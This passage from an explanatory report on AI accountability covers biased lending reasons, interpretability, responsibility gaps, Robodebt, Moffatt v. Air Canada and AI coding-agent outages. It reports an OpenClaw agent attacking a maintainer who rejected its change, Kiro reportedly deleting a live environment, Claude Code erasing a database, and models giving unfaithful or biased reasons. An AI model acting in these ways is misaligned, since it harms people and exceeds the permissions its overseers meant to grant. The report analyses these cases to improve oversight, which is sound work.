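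Training a model to reason may not solve this. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports that reasoning models are more faithful than others but far from perfect. Arcuschin and colleagues found that a reasoning model cited the factors they tested about as often as a comparable non-reasoning model did.

Stated reasons can also differ between groups when the decisions do not. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) gave four small open models two versions of each of 8,373 real American mortgage applications that lenders had refused. The applicant's finances were the same in both, but one version placed the home in a neighbourhood with many minority residents and the other in a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar relative income. Three models refused the version with more minority residents more often. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, one model refused 54.7%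 of applications, compared with 34.0% for the matched white neighbourhoods.

The fourth model, Mistral-7B, made nearly the same decisions for both versions. But when it refused both, it gave significantly more reasons for the minority version in 12 of the 15 combinations of state and ethnic group. An applicant who wants to try again must address each reason, so a longer list is a burden even if the decision is the same. Instructions to avoid bias did not reliably help, and they widened the gap in the use of "other", the vaguest reason and the hardest to contest.

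The models could also choose "credit history" and "employment history" as reasons, but the applications they saw contained neither, so any refusal on those grounds would have been a guess. An insurer can easily check for this by having software reject any reason that refers to a fact missing from the claim file.

### Testing a reason from outside

To test whether tone affects the insurer's system, the builder can take 1,000 stored claims, write a formal and an informal version of each, and run both. Suppose the decisions differ in 60 pairs. If tone made no difference, the system should refuse the informal version in about 30 of them and the formal version in the rest. If it refuses the informal version in 42 and the formal one in 18, chance is an unlikely explanation. A builder who tests dozens of factors needs a stricter standard, because a few will seem to matter by chance.

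Asking the model what would have changed its answer isn't enough. Arcuschin and colleagues cite Mayne and colleagues (2025), who found that language models cannot reliably identify the smallest change to an input that would change their answer. The method Arcuschin and colleagues use finds only factors that a person or model thinks to test, and a rewritten application may differ from the original in more ways than intended. A factor it finds may also be legitimate.

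Written reasons are still worth keeping. Nguyen and colleagues argue that auditors can use them as evidence even if the model produced them after the decision, because accountability depends on the account that someone offers. In their experiments, further training and new instructions each changed the kind of reasons that models gave. A sudden change in the reasons is therefore worth investigating, even if nobody believes they describe what happened inside the model. The insurer's log of model versions and instructions may show the cause.

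### Running a system that nobody can read

*Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2021) examines eight AI projects at the Danish Business Authority, a government agency with about 700 staff that registers companies and checks their documents. The study draws on interviews, internal documents and observation. Some of the models were too complex to explain, so the agency controlled the conditions in which they worked. The paper compares this to keeping people out of a marked area around a factory robot so that the robot does not have to deal with them.

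One neural network checks whether a document has a signature. When an outside evaluator gave it a picture of a wooden toy animal, it classified the picture as a signed document. Its training data contained only scans and photographs of black-and-white documents, so its output for any other picture was unpredictable. The agency therefore added a filter so that only photographs and scans of documents reach the network.

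The agency gave each model a narrow task and kept the systems loosely connected, so that a fault in one was less likely to spread. It did not let the models learn from new cases during use. Instead, data scientists and case workers periodically retrained them together, which helped the case workers understand what each model could do. For some models, case workers could change the threshold or switch off the output.

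If a company asks why the agency rejected its document, the case worker doesn't have to explain the neural network. A data scientist at the agency gave this as the answer: "I have looked at the document. It is not signed." That is better than any account of the network's calculations because it gives the actual grounds for the rejection and the company can check it.

This works well for signatures because a person can verify the result in seconds, but suspected fraud is harder to check. The agency had case workers verify every decision its customer-facing models suggested, but the experiments on human review give less reason to rely on such checks when the right answer isn't visible on the page. Asatiani and colleagues could not follow the long-term effects, so the case shows that the approach is workable, but not how many errors it prevents.

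The insurer could use similar restrictions. If tone should not affect a decision, the insurer can have customers enter the date, cause and amount in fixed fields, and withhold their free text from the model. The comparison of costs before launch suggested that the system should not be allowed to refuse claims. With that restriction, the pipe claim would have gone to an adjuster, who could have seen that the plumber came on a Sunday night.

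Another remedy is to make the system do less. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five companies that developed AI. The development lead at a small healthcare software firm said that the firm had cut some functions to make its system more predictable. According to the lead, unexplained results became less common, and the firm had been able to explain every faulty result so far. This is one person's account, without figures, but people at two other companies also mentioned narrowing or cutting functions to deal with unpredictable behaviour. An owner who does the same should compare the errors avoided with the work that returns to staff.

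### Records of the whole decision

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that explanations of a model miss much of what a reviewer needs, because problems often begin outside it. They propose keeping records of the whole process, from the decision to buy or build a system to the investigation of complaints. For the pipe claim, these might include:

| Stage | Records |
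|---|---|
| Commissioning | Why the insurer let software refuse claims, who approved this, and what information the vendor must provide |
| Model building | Which past claims trained the model, who labelled them, and how it performed on new customers' claims |
| Decision-making | The invoice as the model received it, the model version, score and threshold, anything staff did, and the letter |
| Investigation | Audit results, the complaint, and any changes that followed |

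The idea comes from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. Courts generally ask whether a body reached its decision properly, not whether the decision was right. For example, the body must consider all relevant information and nothing irrelevant. A reviewer can check much of this by looking at which facts the designers chose and which data the model received, without understanding the model's calculations. Cobbe and colleagues do not want to impose the legal standards of public bodies on private companies, but they think reviewing the whole process would help both.

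Records like these could settle whether the insurer was justified in refusing the pipe claim. Unlike an attribution of the score, they might show that the test before launch included only nine claims from new customers. In that case, the insurer had no good evidence for letting the system refuse such claims.

The records have to show what people actually did, since daily work often departs from the written procedure. But keeping everything would be expensive, put customers' private data at risk and make the useful facts hard to find. Cobbe and colleagues recommend choosing information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the person who will review it. For example, an ombudsman needs the invoice and the policy terms, while an engineer may need the technical log.

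A sound process can still produce a wrong refusal, so the insurer also needs to audit outcomes and have a way to correct individual cases.

### Should important decisions use only readable models?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand directly, instead of opaque models with explanations added afterwards. Asatiani and colleagues summarise part of the case from a 2019 paper. When data are limited and the outcome is uncertain, many models are usually almost equally accurate, and there is a good chance that at least one of them is interpretable. A company may therefore assume that it must give up accuracy to get an interpretable model only because it has not looked for one.

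The opposing view is that good test results can be enough without an explanation. People rely on many things they do not understand, and a customer with a valid claim may care more about being paid than about whether the insurer understands its model. If an opaque model makes fewer mistakes, insisting on one that people can understand harms those affected by the extra mistakes.

Suppose the insurer's opaque model is 97% accurate and the best readable one is 96%. The readable model makes 80 more errors a month, which cost about 61,000 euros at an average of 767 euros each. But staff who can read its rules may notice one that wrongly refuses new customers. If that rule causes 36 wrong refusals a month, removing it would save 54,000 euros a month, most of the extra cost. Staff might also have found the pattern in a global summary of the opaque model, though less reliably.

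I think Rudin's argument should put the burden of proof on the builder. Before an owner accepts an opaque model for refusals, the builder should have to train a readable one on the same data and show how much less accurate it is. Decisions that rest on a few recorded facts, such as the age of a policy and the price of a repair, are good candidates for a readable model. Reading a blurred invoice is not, but an opaque model is acceptable there because a clerk can check the amount it reads against the photograph.

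Test results are a weaker substitute for understanding when errors are severe or stay hidden, because passing a test is little evidence against rare failures, and many refused customers never complain. But a model's decisions aren't justified just because people can read the model. A rule that refuses every claim from a new customer with an expensive plumber is easy to read, and it would still have refused the Sunday-night claim.

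## Who is accountable when nobody can say why the system decided as it did?

Suppose the insurer's system refuses a valid claim for a stolen bicycle worth 1,500 euros, and nobody can find out why. The builder runs the claim again, and this time the system approves it. The log shows the usual model version and settings, and no reviewer saw the claim. The customer still has not been paid, and the ombudsman asks who is responsible.

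The ombudsman may want someone to blame, someone to explain and justify what the insurer did, or someone to pay. Not knowing why the system refused the claim makes it hard to assign blame, but it is much less of an obstacle to explaining the insurer's conduct or paying the customer. Philosophers who disagree about responsibility for AI often mean different things by it, whether blame, explanation or payment.

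### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He started from a widely shared principle that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. Under this principle, someone is usually responsible when an ordinary machine causes harm. The manufacturer is responsible if the machine fails in normal use, and the operator is responsible if they ignored the manual.

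A learning system learns its behaviour from data and experience, and may keep changing after it leaves the manufacturer. Matthias argued that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control such a system well enough to deserve blame for everything it does. He thought society could either give up these machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility that the traditional ways of assigning it cannot close.

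One reply is that Matthias asks for too much foresight. The head of claims could not have known that the system would refuse this bicycle claim, but the test before launch showed that it would refuse about 80 valid claims a month, and the head of claims signed a document accepting that. Many systems also change less freely than Matthias imagined. The Danish Business Authority, for example, did not let its models learn during use, so its staff could test each new version before relying on it.

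Another reply is that people sometimes answer for outcomes they could not control, because they chose to give up control. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but is responsible for having driven drunk. Similarly, whoever puts an unpredictable system in charge of claims is responsible for that choice. A computer science professor interviewed for *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) compared AI to a dog, saying that someone who is bitten sues the owner, not the dog.

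This second reply works best when the choice was careless. The drunk driver did something wrong before the crash, but a head of claims may have tested the system properly, limited what it could do and checked its results every month. If the system then fails in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, nobody may deserve blame. The gap Matthias describes does exist in such cases, though they are rarer than his argument suggests.

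Ignorance is also a poor excuse when a person could have avoided it. If lack of foresight were always an excuse, an insurer that skipped the launch test would have a better defence than one that tested thoroughly, because it could foresee less.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish the gap in blame from three others. People may be unable to explain a decision to those it affects, public bodies may be unable to account for it to citizens, and those who build or use a system may not realise that preventing harm is part of their job. Matthias's argument is mainly about blame. An organisation can do a lot in advance to narrow the other three gaps by keeping records and deciding who will monitor the system and who will answer questions.

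### Many hands

Sometimes many people could have foreseen a failure, but each contributed only a small part of it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He proposed asking what each official contributed and whether ignorance or pressure excuses them, rather than blaming the person at the top for everything or blaming only the organisation as a whole. His approach is close to the individual accountability that Bovens prefers when a forum imposes penalties.

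Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The software contained errors, but the manufacturer had also removed hardware safety locks, tested the machine poorly and responded badly to early reports. Nissenbaum added three more barriers to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while refusing liability for it.

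The insurer could have the same problem with the 36 valid claims a month that its system refused because they combined a new policy with a high invoice. Suppose the vendor trained the model on very few such claims, and the purchasing team never asked about them. The head of claims signed off after a test that included only nine claims from new customers. A team leader later noticed several similar complaints and did not pass them on.

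If any one of the four could have prevented all 36 refusals, each has to justify their own failure in full. The others' failures don't reduce anyone's responsibility to a quarter. The insurer and the vendor do need to agree on shares of the money, because the 36 customers are short of 54,000 euros a month and the payments to them have to add up to that amount. Even if the insurer recovers half the money from the vendor, its own staff still have to explain what they did.

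Staff may disagree about who is responsible even before anything goes wrong. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose employers used AI in core parts of the business. Some were certain that the AI provider was ultimately accountable, whoever had supplied the data or built the parts. Others thought overall responsibility was unclear because so many organisations contribute to an AI system. Ten of the 15 wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and ten said they had to take other companies' compliance on faith.

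The answers also varied with people's jobs. Staff in areas such as marketing and business development tended to assign accountability to outside providers or the compliance department, while technical staff focused on weaknesses in the systems. Some departments did not want to keep compliance records and thought another department should. The researchers recruited participants through their own networks, so the numbers don't show how common these views are.

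One senior data analyst described a much clearer arrangement. When a model's profitability conflicted with reducing bias, analysts presented the options to senior leaders, who chose according to their financial targets. It is easy to say who made those choices, whether or not one agrees with them. The involvement of many people is less of a problem when an organisation records the decision, the alternatives and the name of the person who chose.

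### The person nearest the failure

People can also be too quick to blame one person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) describes how this happens to human operators who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's metaphor, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

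Her examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misjudged the situation and received much of the blame. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. In both accidents the operators made serious mistakes, but they were working under conditions that other people had designed.

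At the insurer, the fraud team is the most likely crumple zone. It had the power to clear the 320 honest claims that the fraud check flagged in a month, but cleared at most 12. If nobody had told the team that four flags in five were wrong, its members had much less control than their job descriptions suggest, though a manager might still conclude that they were careless.

Before disciplining anyone, the insurer can test this by giving other competent reviewers the same claims, information and time. If they also clear about 4% of the honest claims, replacing the team will achieve nothing, and whoever designed the review has more to explain. The team's conduct needs explaining if the other reviewers clear 60%. Elish's idea is a reason to compare an operator's result with what other people could have done in the same position, though it does not excuse every operator.

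### Can accountability be impossible?

Nguyen and colleagues go further than Thompson or Nissenbaum and argue that, under some arrangements, no amount of effort can make anyone accountable, because there is nobody who can explain, submit to judgement and face consequences. They compiled a list of the conditions that cause this from 15 academic papers, then revised it using 27 interviews with AI professionals, originally conducted for a broader project on accountability. The final list has nine categories and 20 conditions, each with a diagnostic question.

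Several of the questions would be useful to an owner. They include whether a specific person in the organisation is accountable for bad outcomes, whether people can trace an outcome to a decision or a data source, and whether the arrangements will still work after the system changes hands. Another is whether the person formally responsible has the authority to intervene. Nguyen and colleagues call the lack of that authority "nominal responsibility". It came up in only six of the passages they coded, but it describes the position of the recruiting manager whose staff could not correct a score.

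Nguyen and colleagues tried the questions on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people can run on their own computers. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. After a volunteer who helps maintain the library rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him. It used a human-sounding identity, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person who ran it. Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of their 20 conditions in this case.

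That number is less alarming than it may seem. Two of the questions are whether the AI system has the characteristics of a natural person and whether it can understand, experience or learn from consequences. The insurer's invoice reader would fail both, but the head of claims could still be held to account, because software's inability to feel remorse matters only if someone proposes to punish the software.

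The claim that effort cannot help is also partly a matter of definition, because Nguyen and colleagues mean effort that leaves the arrangement as it is. They accept that changing the arrangement can often restore accountability, and that existing measures can resolve some conditions. For example, an organisation where many people share responsibility may be able to allocate it clearly and track who did what. In the matplotlib case, the immediate obstacle was the operator's anonymity. Requiring operators to register their agents would deal with that, even if nobody discovered why the agent wrote the attack.

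The framework is therefore more convincing as a checklist than as proof that accountability can be impossible. Its basis is also narrow, because one researcher coded all the interviews (though the others reviewed the results) and OpenClaw is, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, an extreme case.

Real failures give a better idea of how often an unexplained decision is what actually prevents accountability. For each case below, it helps to ask who could have known about the failure, who could have stopped it and who bore the consequences.

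### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government demanded repayment of welfare benefits under a scheme popularly known as Robodebt. The scheme compared the income people had reported with their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records usually gave a total for a longer period. When people did not explain a difference, or could not find old payslips, the system divided the total evenly across the fortnights.

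Suppose someone earns 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Averaging spreads the 26,000 dollars over all 26 fortnights, which gives an income of 1,000 dollars in each. If the benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100, the system calculates an overpayment of 450 dollars a fortnight. The person receives a demand for 5,850 dollars for the 13 fortnights, despite owing nothing.

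Anyone can follow this calculation, so better explanations of the software would have made no difference. Government officials could see how the figure had been reached, although the people who received the demands often could not.

They also had several warnings. According to the *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), lawyers in the social services department advised in late 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and said that no new legislation was necessary. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior managers that the scheme was producing false debts. That year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. An appeal would have led to a more authoritative ruling, but the department did not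 appeal and carried on with the scheme.

In 2018 an outside law firm gave the social services department draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, about five years after the first legal warning and after its Solicitor-General had also advised that it was unlawful.

Ministers, department heads and senior lawyers could have stopped the scheme much earlier, but welfare recipients bore most of the consequences. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had wrongly claimed about 1.76 billion dollars from some 433,000 people and had collected about 751 million of it. The royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who took their own lives after the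 government pursued them for debts.

Findings about individuals took longer. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of the department that ran the scheme, had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times in total. The commission could not penalise people who had left the public service. The National Anti-Corruption Commission first declined to investigate six people whom the royal commission had referred to it. After an independent review of that decision, it announced in February 2025 that it would investigate them.

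The government repaid the money it had collected and agreed in 2020 to pay another 112 million dollars in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further 475 million, after evidence from the royal commission led victims' lawyers to reopen the case. Taxpayers, not the officials who ignored the warnings, paid the compensation.

Robodebt is therefore a case of many hands, not of a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. It also shows a limit of the argument for readable models, since they help only if someone with authority listens when people object to them.

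### Moffatt v. Air Canada

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Its answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the journey. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within 90 days, but Air Canada refused the reduction.

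In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called the suggestion "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

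Air Canada could have found the error by comparing the chatbot's answer with the correct policy on its own website, and it could have corrected the chatbot or switched it off. The airline pointed out that Moffatt could have followed the link. The tribunal replied that customers have no reason to think one part of a website is more accurate than another. Moffatt was out of pocket for more than a year before receiving about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

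Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The tribunal found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care, and it did not need to know why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. That answers the ombudsman's question about the stolen bicycle, at least in part. The insurer can owe the customer an answer and 1,500 euros even if nobody can explain why its software decided as it did.

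The ruling does not bind other courts. It concerns the company as a whole and does not specify whether Air Canada's web team, its chatbot supplier or the managers in charge of fares should have checked the chatbot's answers. The airline had to work that out for itself, as the insurer would. The ruling also compensated only the customer who brought the case, not any other bereaved customers to whom the chatbot may have given the same answer.

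### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, stopped working for 13 hours. The Financial Times later reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to the system. According to GeekWire's summary of that report, four people familiar with the matter said the agent had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent work without human intervention, and described this outage and another one as "small but entirely foreseeable".

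In a reply published in February 2026, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change. Only one service had failed, which customers use to track their cloud spending, and no customer had contacted Amazon about it. The failure affected one of the company's two regions in mainland China, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. Amazon also denied that a second outage had affected AWS. A spokesperson told GeekWire that the other incident had happened elsewhere in the company.

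Amazon said in a statement that Kiro normally asks for authorisation before it acts, but that the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected" (quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*). The company called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

The two accounts are easier to reconcile than the public argument suggests. Amazon did not say in its published reply whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. If it did, the outage required both that choice and the permission to carry it out, so either a better choice or narrower permissions would have prevented it.

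It is also unclear who the "user" was. The engineer who ran Kiro could have watched it more closely, but someone else may have set up the permissions. AWS could have required a second person to approve such changes, and it later introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. That remedy suggests the missing safeguard was AWS's responsibility as well as the engineer's.

Foreseeing the risk did not require predicting this particular deletion. Suppose an agent chooses a destructive shortcut once in 1,000 tasks, and engineers give it 5,000 tasks a year with full access to live systems. The company should expect about five such incidents a year. If second reviewers stop 80% of them, that falls to about one a year. If the company also removes the permission to delete from nine tasks in ten, it should expect about one incident every ten years. A manager can make both changes without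 knowing why the agent takes the shortcut.

Customers seem to have suffered little, and the engineers received much of the public blame. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Corey Quinn (2026), who writes a newsletter about AWS, argues that the company damaged its own engineers' reputations to protect its AI tool's. This is one critic's opinion, and Amazon's statement did not name any engineer, but the phrase "user error" directs attention to the person nearest the failure. Engadget reports that Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro and tracked adoption closely. Leaders who push staff to use an agent share responsibility for making its permissions safe.

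Blame is easier to assign when one person makes all the choices. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev let Anthropic's Claude Code update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation misidentified what was safe to delete and erased the live system, including years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS and wrote that he had "over-relied" on the agent. He had chosen the tool, removed the checks and nearly lost his own data, so it was reasonable for him to accept the blame. In a large company, different people usually choose the tool, remove the checks and stand to lose the data.

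### Did senior sign-off become compulsory?

Reports conflict about what Amazon changed next, partly because they concern two sets of outages. Amazon itself announced the peer review rule that followed the AWS outage in December. The dispute is about Amazon's shopping website, which had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that one of them kept customers from checking out or seeing prices for about six hours.

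The Financial Times reported on an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the technology behind Amazon's website. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, writes that the email reportedly announced new safeguards, including a requirement for more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon told Rogelberg that there was no such requirement, and in a March 2026 statement it called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools false.

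Both versions could be accurate if Treadwell proposed a rule that Amazon never introduced, but neither side has said this happened. The uncertainty matters to anyone who has to hold the company to account. If senior sign-off is compulsory, a senior engineer has approved each of these changes and can be asked about it; otherwise, a junior engineer may have to answer for a change alone.

The cause of the March incidents is also disputed. Amazon said only one involved AI tools and none involved code written by AI. In that one, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company admitted that its systems had let the mistake have "broader impact than it should have". Roytburg reports, citing the Financial Times, that a document for an internal meeting first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone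 deleted the reference before the meeting.

The deletion may have corrected an error or hidden an embarrassing cause. Either way, attendees were less able to ask about what had been removed. An organisation that wants a useful incident review should keep the earlier draft and record who changed the suspected cause and why.

### Dividing accountability so that someone can answer

The cases suggest dividing accountability by decisions that people made, since these are usually easier to trace than whatever happened inside the software. At the insurer, the division might look like this:

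| Duty | Who answers | What they should be able to produce |
|---|---|---|
| The choice to deploy | The executive who approved the use, and the head of claims who signed off | The test results, the expected errors and the alternatives they rejected |
| The limits | The head of claims for what the system may decide, the head of IT for what it can actually do | The approved limits, and a recent check that the software enforces them |
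| The response to warnings | A named manager for each warning | The warning, the date, the decision and the reasons |
| Repair | The head of complaints | A list of the people affected and what each has received |

The vendor also has duties, which depend on the law and the contract. The insurer should still name its own staff in every row, because a customer or an ombudsman will come to the insurer first.

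The executive belongs in the first row because pressure to automate often comes from above. If the chief executive wants software to settle 80% of claims, the head of claims should estimate in writing how many wrong refusals that will cause. A chief executive who goes ahead anyway is accountable for the target, and the head of claims for the accuracy of the estimate. Without that record, the head of claims could easily be blamed for the chief executive's decision.

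Each limit needs two named people responsible for it because the written rule may differ from the permissions in the software, as Amazon's phrase "broader permissions than expected" suggests. Once a month, the head of IT could use a test account to try to make the claims system pay 5,001 euros when its limit is 5,000. If the payment goes through, the insurer has found the problem before the system exceeds the limit on a real claim.

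The team that runs Kiro's servers has set such limits for an agent that investigates faults. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. The agent produced a diagnosis and a recommendation within 14 minutes, and an engineer then decided what to do. Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read information, which makes them safe and reversible, and the team can put controls on the rest. An agent like this can still mislead the engineer with a wrong diagnosis, but it has far fewer ways to cause an outage by itself.

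Robodebt failed most clearly in its handling of warnings, and staff elsewhere also have reasons to keep quiet. Some professionals McCormack and colleagues interviewed had noticed bias but felt unable to act, because they expected resistance or leaders had dismissed their concerns before. A named manager should therefore have to answer each serious warning by a deadline, and staff need a way to take warnings to someone above that manager.

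It can make sense to act on a warning before anyone knows whether it is right. Suppose an adjuster warns that the system has begun to refuse an additional 80 valid claims a month. Having staff check every refusal for two weeks would cost 8,000 euros (400 refusals at 20 euros each). If the adjuster is right, 40 more customers would otherwise lose 1,500 euros each in that time, or 60,000 euros in total. Even if staff catch only half of these errors, the checks are worth their cost as long as the adjuster is more than 27% likely to be right. A warning that the whole scheme is unlawful deserves a faster response, because every decision adds to the harm.

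Everyone the system wrongly refuses should be compensated, whether or not they complain. If it wrongly refuses 80 claims a month and only the 20 customers who complain are paid, the other 60 are still owed a total of 90,000 euros. Finding them means reopening refusals, which costs up to 16,000 euros for the 800 made in a month. The head of claims has a reason not to look hard, because every mistake found makes the department's results worse. The head of complaints should therefore be responsible for the list of people affected, even if the money comes out of the claims budget.

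The head of claims can show the ombudsman who approved automatic refusals, how many errors the insurer expected, and whether this month's audit found more, even if nobody knows why the system refused the bicycle claim. The builder should keep trying to find out why. The insurer should pay the customer the 1,500 euros once an adjuster confirms that the policy covers the bicycle, without waiting for the builder or the ombudsman.

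## What does the law require of organisations that use these systems?

The insurer can decide who inside the company is responsible for the stolen bicycle claim, but the law determines who is accountable to regulators and courts. Most laws on automated decisions place their duties on the company, and only a few also name a person. The best known of these laws, the EU's AI Act of 2024, probably has little effect on the claims system.

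The AI Act's detailed rules apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some of these systems are part of regulated products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices. Others serve a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring.

### Is the claims system high-risk?

The only insurance uses in Annex III are risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, places claims management for health insurance outside this category. Checking whether a policy covers a claim is a different task from assessing or pricing a risk, even if the result affects what the customer gets from the policy. Property claims, such as those for burst pipes or stolen bicycles, are even further from the category because they don't involve life or health insurance.

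In one of the Commission's examples, a system flags applications for public sickness benefit as possibly fraudulent, and a case handler then investigates. The system is high-risk because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. The insurer's fraud check has much the same effect on its customers, and staff refuse nearly every claim it flags, but the benefits category covers public assistance, not private insurance.

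A system's classification can change if its use changes. According to the law firm William Fry, if a system has a broad purpose that includes one high-risk use, the whole system is high-risk. An insurer that bought a single system to settle claims and price health cover would therefore have to treat all of it as high-risk.

The European Commission's interpretation isn't final either. It published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) for comment in May, and the target for the final version is the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national authorities are expected to follow them, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out. The head of claims should keep a dated note of why the system is not high-risk, and review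 it when the final guidelines appear or another team starts using the output.

### What a deployer of a high-risk system must do

The municipality that was considering a recruitment tool is in a different position, because a tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk. Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties (full text in the European Commission's *Article 26*). The 2026 amendment did not change the article's wording, as the consolidated version in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

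| Duty under Article 26 | What it could mean for the municipality |
|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions for use | A tool for ranking applicants does not decide which employees to dismiss |
| Appoint overseers with competence, training, authority and support | Recruiters get the time and the power to depart from the ranking |
| Use relevant and sufficiently representative input data, where the deployer controls the data | Someone checks the questions that the municipality adds itself |
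| Monitor the system and inform the provider where relevant | Someone compares the rankings with recruiters' own judgement |
| Suspend the system if it may present a risk, and tell the provider or distributor and the authority | Use stops if scores seem to put women at a disadvantage |
| Report serious incidents immediately | The municipality does not wait for the vendor to find the cause |
| Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months | Logs last as long as an applicant might reasonably complain |
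| Tell the people affected | Applicants learn that the system helps to rank them |

The definition of "serious incident" in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes a malfunction that leads to a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination can qualify even if nobody is physically hurt.

Deployers must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If a lender that waits a year to see whether borrowers repay kept its logs for only six months, it would delete the evidence before learning the result. Banks and insurers meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law, and they keep the logs with the records those rules already require.

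Article 14 also makes the provider responsible for human oversight. The provider must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A vendor could argue that the recruitment tool satisfies Article 14 because recruiters can ignore the ranking, even though doing so takes a lot of work. The recruiters have a better argument under Article 26, which says the municipality must give its overseers "necessary support". That ought to include enough time to disagree.

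Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment must describe the process, how long and how often the system will run, who may be affected, the specific harms, the human oversight, and what the deployer will do if the harms occur. The deployer sends the results to the authority and updates the assessment when the facts change. A municipality must carry out this assessment for its recruitment tool, but a private employer that buys the same tool usually does not have to.

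Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to an explanation from the deployer. It covers decisions that are based on the output of most Annex III systems and have legal or similarly significant effects, if the person believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected applicant could use this right even though a recruiter made the final choice. The municipality would then need to know how far the recruiter relied on the ranking, which an explanation of the model cannot show.

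### When a user takes on the provider's duties

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. It must then draw up technical documentation, run a quality management system, put the system through a conformity assessment and register it.

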